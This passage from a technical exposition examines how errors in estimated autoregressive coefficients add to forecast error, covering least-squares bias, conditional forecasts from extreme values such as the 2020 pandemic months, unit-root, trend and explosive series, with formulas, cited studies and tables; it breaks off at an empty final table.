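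Simulations are even less reliable for very persistent series. Fuller and Hasza's 1980 simulations give an MSFE of 1.31σ² for β₁ = 0.99 and ten observations, while the exact value is 1.34σ². Magnus and Pesaran attribute the poor accuracy near β₁ = 1 to using the same number of replications for every coefficient, when persistent series need many more.

Ericsson and Marquez (1989), in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models*, test a more general approximation that also covers forecasts several periods ahead. For a linear dynamic system, it adds the effect of coefficient error to that of future shocks. They compare it with exact and simulated values for the AR(1) and find it a good approximation. They also note that confidence intervals in practice usually account only for future shocks.

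### Least squares underestimates persistence

In a short sample, the estimated coefficients are biased. Least squares tends to underestimate a positive β₁, so the series appears less persistent than it is.

This happens because the error in the estimate is ΣY(t−1)u(t)/ΣY(t−1)², and the shocks affect both the numerator and the denominator. When the shocks in a sample often have the same sign as the previous value, the numerator is positive and the estimate is too high. But these shocks also push the series further from zero, which increases the denominator and shrinks the error. When the shocks often have the opposite sign, the series stays closer to zero, so the denominator is smaller and the error is larger. Underestimates are therefore larger than overestimates on average. If β₁ is negative, overestimates are larger, so the estimate is again too close to zero on average.

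Adding an intercept makes the bias worse for most series. Least squares then measures each value from the sample mean, which lies closer to the data than the true mean does. The series therefore seems to return to its mean faster than it really does. Kiviet and Phillips (2009), in *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias*, give these approximations for the average error in b₁:

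- without an intercept, −2β₁/T
- with an intercept, −(1 + 3β₁)/T

When the model has an intercept and T = 50, the estimated coefficient averages about 0.45 if the true value is 0.5, and about 0.83 if it is 0.9. Kiviet and Phillips simulated 500,000 samples for each case and found that the bias ranges from about 10% of the coefficient at T = 50 to 40% or more at T = 10.

The formula for a model with an intercept dates from the 1950s. Kiviet and Phillips show that it applies whether the series starts at a fixed value or a random one, because the starting value affects only the next term of the approximation, which is of order 1/T². Including this term often improves accuracy when β₁ is moderate, but it can make the approximation much worse when β₁ is close to 1, because the term has 1 − β₁ in its denominator.

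The US inflation example shows how much the bias depends on persistence. For quarterly changes in inflation, with a coefficient of −0.238 and T = 172, the formula gives a bias of −0.002, compared with a standard error of 0.097. If inflation itself followed an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.84, the bias would be −0.02.

### What the bias does to forecasts

An estimate of β₁ that is too low makes forecasts return to the mean too quickly, so they tend to be too low after an unusually high value and too high after an unusually low one. These errors offset each other on average. Bao shows that forecasts from a stationary AR(1) are unbiased up to terms of order 1/T for any distribution of the shocks. The errors may not offset each other if the series starts away from its long-run mean, because the latest value is then more likely to be on one side of the mean.

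These errors increase the MSFE even when they cancel on average, though usually not by much. With β₁ = 0.5, T = 50 and an intercept, a bias of −0.05 lowers the forecast by 0.06σ when the latest value is one standard deviation (1.15σ) above the mean. Squaring this gives 0.003σ², less than a tenth of the total coefficient term of about 0.04σ².

This calculation suggests a much larger effect for a persistent series, but it is misleading there. With β₁ = 0.9 and T = 19, the bias is about −0.19. Multiplying its square by the variance of the series gives 0.20σ², which is more than the entire exact coefficient term of 0.168σ². The calculation goes wrong partly because an AR(1) with an intercept effectively forecasts from the sample mean:

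forecast ≈ sample mean + b₁ × (latest value − sample mean)

The slope error multiplies the latest value's distance from the sample mean. In a short, persistent sample, this distance tends to be smaller than the distance from the true mean, because the sample mean moves with the data. Large latest values also tend to coincide with small coefficient errors, as they do in a random walk.

*Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (Ledolter, 2009) uses simulations to compare forecasts from ordinary least squares with forecasts from two bias-corrected versions. In these simulations, the estimation bias has little effect on point forecasts, but it makes prediction intervals too narrow more than one step ahead.

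The conclusion may not hold for every autoregression. *Forecasting autoregressive time series with bias-corrected parameter estimators* (2003) describes how small-sample bias can reduce forecast accuracy and tests several corrections in models with a linear time trend. The bias can be more severe in these models because least squares must estimate both the trend and the persistence around it. Kiviet and Phillips find extremely large biases in models with a trend when the autoregressive coefficient is high and the sample is very small.

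### Bounds for autoregressions with many lags

Exact calculations like those for the AR(1) are difficult with many lags. Another approach is to prove an upper limit on the error that holds for every sample above some minimum size.

Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2001), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Autoregressive Time Series Modeling*, bound the coefficient error for stationary series with normal shocks and infinitely many lags, whose coefficients shrink exponentially. The forecaster fits only p of the lags, using least squares slightly modified to keep the estimates from becoming enormous. To simplify the proof, they estimate the coefficients from the first half of the data.

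Their limit on the MSFE in excess of σ² has a part proportional to p/T for coefficient error, a part for the omitted lags and a small part for the modification of least squares. The coefficient part therefore grows with the number of lags and shrinks with the sample size, as in the k/T rule. But the limit also includes a multiplying constant that depends on the type of series, so it is less useful for calculating the error of a particular forecast.

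The part for omitted lags falls rapidly as p increases. Balancing it against coefficient error leads to a number of lags of about

p = ln T / (2 ln r)

Here r > 1 measures how quickly the true coefficients fade, and a larger r means they fade faster. The remaining error is then of order (ln T)/T. Goldenshluger and Zeevi argue that no forecasting method can achieve a faster rate for the worst series in the class they consider.

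They illustrate the formula with series in which each value is the current shock plus a fraction of the previous shock. Such a series is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many lags. The table shows the results of their formula, rounded down, for samples of 100 and 1,000 observations.

| Fraction of the previous shock | r | Lags for T = 100 | Lags for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
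| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 21 | 32 |

In the last row, the number of lags rises by only about half when the sample grows tenfold, so by the k/T rule the coefficient term falls from about 21% of the shock term to 3%. A slowly fading series can therefore have a substantial coefficient term in a sample of 100, even though it is stationary and the forecaster uses a sensible number of lags.

*Non-asymptotic Closed-Loop System Identification using Autoregressive Processes and Hankel Model Reduction* (Lee and Lamperski, 2019) proves a bound for a more complicated problem from control engineering. The model forecasts a system's outputs from past outputs and inputs, and a feedback controller may adjust the inputs in response to the outputs. The bound has separate terms for unpredictable noise, the limited number of lags, a later step that simplifies the fitted model, and the limited amount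 of data.

The data term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much under the k/T rule. The results are compatible because Lee and Lamperski prove only an upper limit on the error, which may fall faster.

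## Forecasts made from an unusual recent value

The k/T rule describes the average MSFE over all the latest values a series might have. But a forecaster already knows the latest values, and errors in the coefficients matter more when these values are unusual. Suppose the estimated slope of an AR(1) is 0.1 too high and the estimated mean is correct. The slope error raises the one-step forecast by 0.1 points when the latest value is one point above the mean, and by 0.5 points when it is five points above.

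The average MSFE is useful for choosing a forecasting method that will be used repeatedly. The conditional MSFE averages only over cases with the same latest p values, which are the values an AR(p) uses, so it is useful for deciding how far to trust the next forecast. According to *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020), Kabaila considered both versions in 1993 when constructing prediction intervals.

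### The regression formula

In an ordinary regression, the MSFE for a given set of regressors is

σ²[1 + x'(X'X)⁻¹x]

For an autoregression, the symbols have these meanings:

- σ² is the variance of the shocks, and the 1 in the brackets gives the shock term.
- x is the list x(T), a 1 followed by the latest p values, and x' is the same list written as a row.
- X is a table with T rows and k columns. Each row contains a 1 and the lags for one date in the estimation sample.
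- X'X is a k × k matrix. Each entry multiplies two columns of X together, date by date, and adds up the products.
- (X'X)⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix. Multiplying it by σ² gives the variance matrix of the coefficient errors.

The forecast multiplies the coefficient errors by the current lags, x, so the coefficient term is σ²x'(X'X)⁻¹x. This term is small when the sample contains many dates with lags like the current ones, and large when the current lags are far from any in the sample.

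In practice, the standard error of the regression replaces the unknown σ. Estima's *Standard Errors of Forecast*, part of the manual for the statistics package RATS, gives the square root of the formula and warns that it works only one step ahead. The package's main forecasting instructions leave out the coefficient term, so for an autoregression with constant shock variance they report the same standard error however unusual the latest value is.

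With one lag and an intercept, the matrix calculation reduces to

x'(X'X)⁻¹x = 1/T + (Y(T) − m)²/S

Here m is the average of the lagged values in the sample and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. The 1/T comes from uncertainty about the level of the series, and the other part comes from uncertainty about the slope. S is T times the sample variance of the lags. If z is the latest value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, then

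conditional MSFE ≈ σ²[1 + (1 + z²)/T]

The average of z² over all dates is 1, which gives the same 2/T as the k/T rule. The table shows how much coefficient error adds for particular values of z.

| z | Added to MSFE, T = 50 | Added to RMSFE, T = 50 | Added to MSFE, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 52% | 23% | 13% |
| 7 | 100% | 41% | 25% |

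The coefficient term equals the shock term at about z = 7 with 50 observations and about z = 14 with 200, and exceeds it at larger values. In a normally distributed series, z is beyond 2 in either direction on about one date in 22, and beyond 5 on fewer than one in a million. Such extreme values therefore hardly affect the average, but economic series reach them more often than a normal distribution implies.

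The forecast of US inflation for early 2005 started from the latest change, 1.88 points, which was not unusual at about 1.1 standard deviations from the mean. With T = 172, coefficient error adds 1.3% to the MSFE, compared with 1.2% on average.

With several lags, a combination of values can be unusual even if each value is ordinary. In an AR(2) with 50 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, coefficient error adds 4% to the MSFE if the last two values are both one standard deviation above the mean. It adds 13% if the latest value is one standard deviation above the mean but the value before it is at the mean. Jumps of that size are rare in such a persistent series, so the sample contains little information about what follows them.

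Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, says that coefficient error could be "non-trivial" with fewer than about 50 observations, but is usually less important than doubts about the model and the effect of outliers. This is reasonable for ordinary starting values, but at z = 5 the coefficient term is 13% of the shock term even with 200 observations.

### Why the formula works with lagged values

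The lags in an autoregression contain earlier shocks, so we cannot hold the regressors X fixed and let the shocks vary, as the textbook derivation does. Fixing all the lags and the true coefficients also fixes every shock in the sample except the last. The latest values also affect the estimated coefficients.

In 1981, Wayne Fuller and David Hasza showed that the regression formula is still a good guide. They derived the MSFE of a stationary AR(p) with normal shocks, given its last p values, and kept all terms up to order 1/T. The result resembles the regression formula. Magnus and Pesaran quote its average version for an AR(1) with an intercept, which is the k/T rule. Fuller and Hasza also proved that, for both stationary and nonstationary series, the usual estimate from the regression formula is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true MSFE as the sample grows.

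In the stationary case, consistency alone is little reason to use a formula. The coefficient term shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so a formula that ignored it would also be consistent. The agreement in the terms of order 1/T is more useful, because those terms contain the effect of the latest value.

Two years earlier, the econometrician Peter Phillips had approximated the whole distribution of the forecast error in an AR(1), given the latest value, by a normal distribution with an adjusted mean and variance. *The Joint Distribution of Forecast Errors in the AR(1) Model* (Kemp, 1991) extends this approximation to the joint distribution of the errors in forecasts for several future dates.

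An AR(1) without an intercept shows why the mean needs adjusting. A stationary series of this kind with normal shocks has the same statistical properties when it runs backwards. So we can start from the latest value and treat the earlier ones as if they came afterwards. A least-squares slope for this reversed series has the usual bias of about −2β₁/T. The slope in the actual forecast has the same numerator, but its denominator includes the square of the oldest value instead of the latest one. This changes the average estimate by about β₁(z² − 1)/T. Given the latest value, the total bias is therefore about

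β₁(z² − 3)/T

Squaring this bias gives a term of order 1/T², so it does not appear in Fuller and Hasza's result. This term is negligible for moderate z. With β₁ = 0.5 and T = 50, the bias at z = 2 is 0.01.

At z = 5 the bias is too large to ignore. A normal series usually climbs to such a value over several periods, and the climb makes the series look more persistent than it is. The average least-squares estimate of the slope rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7, so the forecast is too high by roughly one standard deviation of the series. The square of this bias alone is more than twice the 0.52σ² in the table. The table's figures for large z therefore apply only if the coefficients are estimated from data that end before the unusual movement begins.

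*A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals* (Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes, 2017) uses a similar separation to justify the standard confidence intervals for a conditional mean. These intervals usually rest on the two-series assumption of early theory, but the paper instead splits a single series into two parts. It proves that the resulting intervals coincide with the standard ones in large samples for many kinds of time series model. This supports the standard intervals when the latest value is ordinary, but an extreme value in a short sample can still distort the estimates.

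### A distant starting value or a larger shock variance

A large shock leaves the series far from its mean, and it may also signal that the next shocks will be larger than usual. These effects enter different parts of the MSFE. Suppose the coefficients come from T ordinary observations, but the next shock has a standard deviation of sσ instead of σ. For an AR(1) with an intercept,

conditional MSFE ≈ s²σ² + σ²(1 + z²)/T

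The table gives the result for T = 50.

| Latest value, z | Size of next shock, s | Shock term | Coefficient term | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1σ² | 0.02σ² | 1.01σ |
| 5 | 1 | 1σ² | 0.52σ² | 1.23σ |
| 0 | 5 | 25σ² | 0.02σ² | 5.00σ |
| 5 | 5 | 25σ² | 0.52σ² | 5.05σ |

Additional ordinary data would reduce the effect of a distant starting value, but not the effect of larger shocks. When both occur, the larger shocks account for most of the total forecast error.

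### Forecasts in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic severely tested forecasts made from unusual values. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020 alone, to 14.7%. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, evaluate forecasts they published every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Their vector autoregression combines eleven monthly and quarterly series, with data starting in 1964. For the main forecasts, they estimated the coefficients from data up to January 2020 but started the forecasts from the latest available values.

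At the end of April, the model had little data beyond March. It forecast that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%. GDP actually fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. The starting values were not yet extreme, and adding the newest data to the estimation sample hardly changed the forecasts. Most of the forecast error therefore came from future shocks.

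A month later, the starting values included the April collapse, and the model forecast that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. In fact, GDP returned to its earlier level and unemployment fell below 6%. When Schorfheide and Song also included the pandemic months in the estimation sample, the median GDP forecast for late 2020 fell from about −20% to below −40%. Both forecasts started from the same values, so the change in the estimated coefficients caused the extra 20-point drop.

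Errors in the coefficients estimated from data up to January may explain part of the remaining miss, but probably not all of it. In the model's historical data, economic shocks had lasting effects, whereas much of the April collapse reversed quickly. An extreme starting value magnifies this kind of model error, as it does coefficient error. Professional forecasters, who could use their judgement about lockdowns, predicted a much faster recovery. From July, however, the model did about as well as they did, even though it still used the January coefficients.

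Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, examine how a few extreme months can distort a model's estimated coefficients. They fit a monthly model of US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices to data from December 1988 to May 2020. They estimate that the standard deviation of the shocks was about 17 times its normal size in March 2020, 70 times in April and 20 times in May. When they treat these months like any others, the estimated effects of a shock become explosive.

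For example, if an AR(1) with a slope of 0.5 has 365 ordinary months and one value of 70σ, that value accounts for about 90% of the sum of squared lags in the denominator of the slope estimate. A shock of 20σ in the following month then moves the estimate by about 0.26, while the usual standard error in a sample of this length is less than 0.05.

Lenza and Primiceri divide each month's data, including its lags, by the estimated size of that month's shocks. The resulting coefficients imply much the same responses as those from a sample ending in February 2020. They conclude that dropping the extreme months is acceptable for estimating coefficients, but "vastly underestimates uncertainty" in forecasts because it assumes that shocks immediately return to normal.

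Weighting the extreme months can preserve some information that dropping them would discard. In the AR(1) example, dividing the lag of 70σ by 20 leaves 3.5σ, which is still as informative about the slope as nine ordinary months. Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* instead uses a separate dummy variable for each extreme month to absorb its unusual movement. It reaches the compatible result that the best setting discounts most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

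The dispute since then has mainly been about how quickly the shock variance returned to normal. Lenza and Primiceri started by assuming that the excess in the shocks' standard deviation would fade by 20% a month after May 2020. Under that assumption, shocks would still be 2.3 times their normal size a year later. Schorfheide and Song applied the method to their own model and found that it gave similar central forecasts for 2021 but unreasonably wide ranges, because the estimated variance fell too slowly. They recommended dropping the data from March to June 2020 instead.

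But their own 90% range for unemployment, made in July 2020 with pre-pandemic coefficients and shock variance, was too narrow. Unemployment fell faster than the range's lower limit. This suggests that shocks were still unusually large in mid-2020, though they shrank faster than Lenza and Primiceri's method implied. In the published version of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2022) say only that dropping the months "may underestimate uncertainty".

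More recent models estimate changes in shock variance throughout the sample, so researchers don't have to specify when a crisis began. Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, combine a variance that changes gradually with a distribution that allows isolated large shocks. Of the several versions they test on ten US economic series, the best forecasts, both one quarter and one year ahead, come from those whose starting assumptions centre on a constant variance but allow the estimates to move away from it in response to the data.

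## Series with unit roots and explosive series

The last value of a stationary series is only occasionally far from the other values in its sample. A random walk has no mean to return to, so it often ends far from its earlier values, and an explosive series almost always does. Coefficient error therefore matters more for these series. The coefficient term still shrinks in proportion to 1/T for a random walk, but for an explosive series it never vanishes, however long the sample.

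### A random walk fitted without an intercept

Suppose the series is a random walk that starts at zero, Y(t) = Y(t−1) + u(t). The forecaster does not know that the coefficient is 1 and estimates an AR(1) without an intercept. The error in the estimate is

b₁ − 1 = ΣY(t−1)u(t) / ΣY(t−1)²

The variance of the series grows by σ² each period, so the denominator averages about σ²T²/2. In a stationary series it would grow only in proportion to T. The numerator has a standard deviation of about σ²T/√2, so the coefficient error is of order 1/T, smaller than the usual 1/√T. But the latest value, which multiplies this error, has a standard deviation of σ√T. The product is therefore of order σ/√T, and its square is of order σ²/T, the same order as for a stationary series.

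Ing (2001), in *A Note on Mean-squared Prediction Errors of the Least Squares Predictors*, shows that with a unit root the coefficient term is about 2σ²/T, twice the value for a stationary AR(1) without an intercept. With 100 observations, coefficient error raises the RMSFE by 1% instead of 0.5%.

The regression formula helps to explain the 2. For this model, the coefficient term is σ²Y(T)²/S, where S is the sum of squared lags in the denominator above. Adding the next date to the sample increases S by exactly Y(T)², so the ratio Y(T)²/S is the proportional growth in S. In a stationary series, S grows like T, so its proportional growth is about 1/T. In a random walk, S grows like T², and going from T² to (T+1)² is a proportional increase of about 2/T.

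This argument is incomplete because the regression formula treats the lags as fixed, but each shock in a random walk changes all the later lags. Ing and Sin (2006), in *On prediction errors in regression models with nonstationary regressors*, prove that the answer is still correct. They add up the squared effects of coefficient error over all the forecasts a forecaster could have made during the sample. An earlier theorem by Ching-Zong Wei implies that this total is about σ² times the logarithm of S, or 2σ² ln T. Summing a coefficient term of 2σ²/t over each date t gives the same total.

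The coefficient term is this small only because the coefficient error tends to be small when the latest value of a random walk is large. If the two were independent, the term would be about 13.3σ²/T, and with T = 100, coefficient error would typically move the forecast by 0.36σ instead of 0.14σ.

Ing and Sin find the same pattern when the forecaster predicts one variable from the previous value of another variable that follows a random walk. If the shocks to the two variables have equal variances, the average squared coefficient error is about 5.6/T² when the shocks are uncorrelated and 13.3/T² when they are perfectly correlated. The coefficient term is 2σ²/T in both cases, so correlated shocks make the coefficient estimate less precise but do not make the forecasts worse.

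### Several lags and more than one unit root

Some series are still nonstationary after being differenced once. A series has d unit roots if it takes d rounds of differencing to make it stationary. For example, if inflation has one unit root, the logarithm of the price index has two, because inflation is the change in that logarithm.

Ing, Sin and Yu (2009), in *Prediction Errors in Nonstationary Autoregressions of Infinite Order*, study autoregressions without an intercept, fitted to the original series instead of its differences. If the model has enough lags to be correct, the coefficient term is approximately

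(k + d²)σ²/T

This is the sum of two parts:

- (k − d)σ²/T for the stationary part of the model
- d(d + 1)σ²/T for the unit roots

With one unit root, the second part is 2σ²/T and the total is (k + 1)σ²/T. Estimating the unit root therefore adds as much forecast error as estimating two coefficients in a stationary model. With two unit roots, the second part is 6σ²/T and the total is (k + 4)σ²/T. An AR(2) fitted to such a series has a coefficient term of 6σ²/T, three times the stationary value.

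The growth argument explains these numbers. With several regressors, the determinant of X'X takes the place of S. Adding a date with lags x multiplies this determinant by 1 + x'(X'X)⁻¹x, so the term x'(X'X)⁻¹x in the regression formula is again the proportional growth. If the determinant grows like Tᵍ, the coefficient term is about gσ²/T.

To find g when d = 2, we can replace the k lags with the latest level, the latest change and k − 2 lags of the twice-differenced series, which does not alter the forecasts. The twice-differenced series is stationary, so the sum of squares of each of its lags grows like T. The change behaves like a random walk, so its sum of squares grows like T². The level is the sum of the changes and reaches order T^1.5, so its sum of squares grows like T⁴. The determinant grows like the product of these sums of squares, which gives g = (k − 2) + 2 + 4 = k + 4. For d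 unit roots, the powers 2, 4, …, 2d add up to d(d + 1).

The table shows how much this matters for US inflation. An AR(4) for the change in inflation is equivalent to an AR(5) for inflation or an AR(6) for the logarithm of the price index. The table compares the three with T = 172, assuming that inflation has a unit root and leaving out the intercept.

| Series in the model | k | d | Stationary part | Unit-root part | RMSFE above σ |
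|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in inflation | 4 | 0 | 4σ²/T | 0 | 1.2% |
| Inflation | 5 | 1 | 4σ²/T | 2σ²/T | 1.7% |
| Logarithm of the price index | 6 | 2 | 4σ²/T | 6σ²/T | 2.9% |

The stationary part is the same in every row because all three models estimate the same four short-run coefficients. The other rows also include the error from estimating unit roots that the first model assumes. Avoiding this error is worthwhile only if the assumption is roughly right, and judging whether it is right is part of choosing among forecasts.

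Fuller and Hasza's 1981 work implied that the effect of coefficient error on the forecast shrinks at the rate 1/√T when there is one unit root. Ing and colleagues point out that this rate alone doesn't show how much of the added forecast error comes from the unit root and how much from the other coefficients. Their result requires independent shocks with a smooth distribution and slightly more than ten finite moments. Normal shocks meet these conditions, but the shocks in some financial series may have tails that are too heavy.

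### Intercepts, drift and trends

Most forecasters include an intercept. In a stationary AR(1), this raises the coefficient term from σ²/T to 2σ²/T, as the k/T rule implies. In a random walk, an intercept of μ, called the drift, makes the series change by μ per period on average. Ing and Yang (2014) show in *Predictor selection for positive autoregressive processes* that the coefficient term for a random walk with drift is 4σ²/T when the forecaster estimates both the intercept and the slope.

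After T periods, drift has moved the series by μT, while the shocks have moved it by only about σ√T. In a long sample, the lag Y(t−1) is therefore close to a straight line in time. Subtracting Y(t−1) from both sides of the equation gives a regression of the change in the series on an intercept and Y(t−1). The true change is μ plus a shock at every date, so the true line is flat. In effect, the forecaster fits a straight line to the changes and uses its value at the end of the sample.

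A fitted line is least accurate at its ends. At date t, the variance of its error is

σ²[1/T + (t − t̄)²/Σ(s − t̄)²]

where t̄ is the middle date and the sum runs over all dates s in the sample. At the middle date, the variance is σ²/T. At the end, the distance from the middle is T/2 and the sum of squared distances is about T³/12, so the second part is

(T²/4)/(T³/12) = 3/T

The total variance is 4σ²/T. The average over all dates in the sample is only 2σ²/T, which is what the k/T rule gives for two coefficients. The rule gives too low a value here because the forecast always starts from the end of the line.

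Ing and Yang's variances for the two estimates lead to the same number. In a large sample, the variance of b₀ is 4σ²/T, the variance of b₁ is 12σ²/(μ²T³) and their covariance is −6σ²/(μT²). For a forecast from Y(T) = μT, the coefficient term is

4σ²/T + μ²T² × 12σ²/(μ²T³) − 2μT × 6σ²/(μT²) = (4 + 12 − 12)σ²/T = 4σ²/T

An intercept that is too high tends to go with a slope that is too low, and this offsets much of the error.

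The coefficient term of 4σ²/T does not depend on the size of the drift μ, but a smaller drift requires a longer sample before this formula applies. If μ is a tenth of σ, the accumulated drift and the random wandering are about equally large after 100 periods. Without drift, the determinant grows like T × T² = T³, which implies a coefficient term of 3σ²/T when the forecaster still estimates an intercept. A weakly drifting series in a moderate sample should therefore have a coefficient term between 3σ²/T and 4σ²/T.

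The same end-point problem affects forecasts of a series that is stationary around a trend. Chi, Ing and Yu (2020), in *Negative Moment Bounds for Stochastic Regression Models with Deterministic Trends*, find that a polynomial trend with q coefficients adds q²σ²/T to the MSFE. A constant adds σ²/T, a straight line 4σ²/T and a quadratic 9σ²/T. Each lag adds the usual σ²/T. A seasonal pattern made of sine and cosine waves adds only σ²/T per coefficient, because the end of the sample is no more extreme than any other part of the cycle. In simulations of several AR(2) models, the results were close to these limits even with 100 observations.

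The table gives the coefficient terms for some common cases.

| Series | Model fitted | Coefficient term |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | AR(1), no intercept | σ²/T |
| Stationary | AR(1) with intercept | 2σ²/T |
| Stationary around a straight line | AR(1) with intercept and time trend | 5σ²/T |
| Random walk | AR(1), no intercept | 2σ²/T |
| Random walk without drift | AR(1) with intercept | 3σ²/T |
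| Random walk with drift | AR(1) with intercept | 4σ²/T |

Chi and colleagues leave open how to extend their result to a model with both a time trend and a unit root. The growth argument suggests that errors in the estimated coefficients add 6σ²/T to the mean squared forecast error when an AR(1) with an intercept and a time trend is fitted to a random walk. The intercept and trend would contribute 4σ²/T of this, and the unit root 2σ²/T.

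### Coefficients close to 1

In an AR(1) with an intercept, the limit jumps from 2σ²/T to 4σ²/T when β₁ reaches 1. In a sample of fixed size the change is gradual, because a series with a coefficient of 0.9999 behaves almost exactly like a random walk for the first 100 periods. A forecaster with a persistent series therefore needs to know which limit is the better approximation for their sample.

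Chan, Ing and Zhang, in *Nearly Unstable Processes*, answer this by letting the coefficient move towards 1 as the sample grows:

β₁ = 1 − c/T^a

Here c is positive, and β₁ approaches 1 faster when a is larger. Real coefficients do not depend on the sample size, but the formula is a way to find approximations that work when β₁ is close to 1 and T is limited.

In this model, every shock is positive, which might suit river flows or pollution levels, and the series starts at zero. If the shocks have mean μ, the model is an ordinary AR(1) with intercept μ and a shock u equal to the original shock minus μ. When β₁ = 1, it is a random walk with drift. When β₁ is below 1, the long-run mean is μ/(1 − β₁), which is very large if β₁ is close to 1.

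| Approach to 1 | Coefficient term |
|---|---|
| a below 1/2 | 2σ²/T |
| a between 1/2 and 1 | σ²/T |
| a = 1 | between σ²/T and 4σ²/T, depending on c |
| β₁ exactly 1 | 4σ²/T |

At a = 1/2, the coefficient term is between σ²/T and 2σ²/T. The formula is

(σ²/T)[1 + c²σ²/(μ² + c²σ²)]

The coefficient term can fall to half its stationary value before rising to twice that value because the series begins far below its long-run mean and has to climb. When a is between 1/2 and 1, the series completes the climb early in the sample and then fluctuates around its mean. The wide range of values during the climb makes the slope estimate very precise, and the latest value is relatively close to the mean, so the slope error has a negligible effect on the forecast. Only the σ²/T from uncertainty about the level remains.

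The boundary is at 1/2 because at that value of a, two contributions to the sum of squared distances from the mean grow at the same rate in T. The climb contributes about μ²T^(3a)/(2c³), and the later fluctuations contribute about σ²T^(1+a)/(2c). The climb dominates when 3a exceeds 1 + a, that is, when a is above 1/2.

At a = 1, the series is still rising when the sample ends. The latest value is therefore far from the sample mean, as in a random walk with drift, so the error in the estimated slope matters again.

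So the middle value depends on the starting point. A series that began near its long-run mean would have no climb to help estimate the coefficients, and its coefficient term should stay near 2σ²/T as long as a is below 1. This also explains why a low starting value could raise or lower the MSFE in Magnus and Pesaran's short samples. It lowered the MSFE only when the series had time to complete much of its climb.

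Chan and colleagues simulate 5,000 samples for each case, with shocks between 0 and 1 that have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The table gives the coefficient terms as multiples of σ²/T. The second column gives the value from their formula for a = 1, with c set to T(1 − β₁).

| β₁ | Formula, T = 100 | Simulated, T = 100 | Simulated, T = 1,000 | Simulated, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
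| 0.86 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 1.95 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.76 | 2.03 |
| 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.42 | 1.98 |
| 0.975 | 2.27 | 2.31 | 1.22 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 1.31 | 1.17 |

With β₁ = 0.95, the multiple falls between 100 and 1,000 observations and then rises to nearly 2. With β₁ = 0.99, it is still far below 2 with 10,000 observations. For these shocks, the formula for a = 1 works best when T(1 − β₁) is no more than about 12. Between about 12 and 300, the formula for a = 1/2 is usually more accurate. The stationary value of 2 is a good approximation only at larger values. The drift in this example is more than twice σ, which makes the climb unusually informative. With a smaller drift, the formula for a = 1/2 stays closer to 2.

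These differences have little effect on the total forecast error. With β₁ = 0.99 and T = 100, the coefficient term is 3.2% of σ² instead of the 2% that the k/T rule gives, so the RMSFE is 1.6% above σ instead of 1.0%.

The jump at β₁ = 1 also depends on using least squares. When all the original shocks are positive, Y(t)/Y(t−1) is always greater than β₁, so the smallest ratio in the sample can serve as an estimate of β₁. Ing and Yang show that if shocks very close to zero are common enough, as with an exponential distribution, this estimate is so precise that the coefficient term is σ²/T for both stationary series and random walks. If such shocks are rare, least squares is better.

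Ing and Yang try both methods on Pennsylvania's cancer death rate, which rose steadily between 1930 and 2000. Over the last eight years, the smallest-ratio forecasts had a mean squared error of 13.0, compared with 17.0 for least squares. Eight forecasts are too few to settle which method is better for this series.

### Explosive series

If β₁ is greater than 1, early shocks grow instead of fading. For an AR(1) that starts at zero and has no intercept, substituting repeatedly for the lagged value gives

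Y(T) = β₁^T × A, where A = u(1)/β₁ + u(2)/β₁² + … + u(T)/β₁^T

Later shocks have tiny weights in A, so A soon becomes nearly constant. From then on, the series is close to an exponential curve, Y(t) ≈ β₁^t × A, whose scale depends on the first few shocks.

The error in the least-squares estimate is again ΣY(t−1)u(t) divided by ΣY(t−1)². *Asymptotics of an Explosive Autoregression under Dependence* studies this ratio for shocks that may depend on each other; the calculation here assumes independent shocks with constant variance. Putting the exponential curve into the denominator gives

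ΣY(t−1)² ≈ A²β₁^(2T)/(β₁² − 1)

The numerator becomes

ΣY(t−1)u(t) ≈ Aβ₁^(T−1) × B, where B = u(T) + u(T−1)/β₁ + u(T−2)/β₁² + …

B depends mainly on the latest shocks and A on the earliest. *Bootstrapping Nonstationary Autoregressive Processes with Predictive Regression Models* (2023) reviews the classical result that such sums become independent of each other in a long sample. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

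b₁ − β₁ ≈ (β₁² − 1)B/(Aβ₁^(T+1))

The coefficient error therefore shrinks exponentially as T grows, far faster than for a random walk. But the forecast multiplies it by Y(T) = β₁^T × A, which grows just as fast:

Y(T)(b₁ − β₁) ≈ (β₁² − 1)B/β₁

Both A and T have dropped out. The variance of B is σ²(1 + 1/β₁² + 1/β₁⁴ + …) = σ²β₁²/(β₁² − 1), so the coefficient term tends to

[(β₁² − 1)²/β₁²] × σ²β₁²/(β₁² − 1) = (β₁² − 1)σ²

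The table shows the two offsetting effects for β₁ = 1.05. The third column gives the coefficient error that would have the typical effect on a forecast when the latest value is of typical size.

| T | Typical size of Y(T) | Corresponding coefficient error | Typical effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
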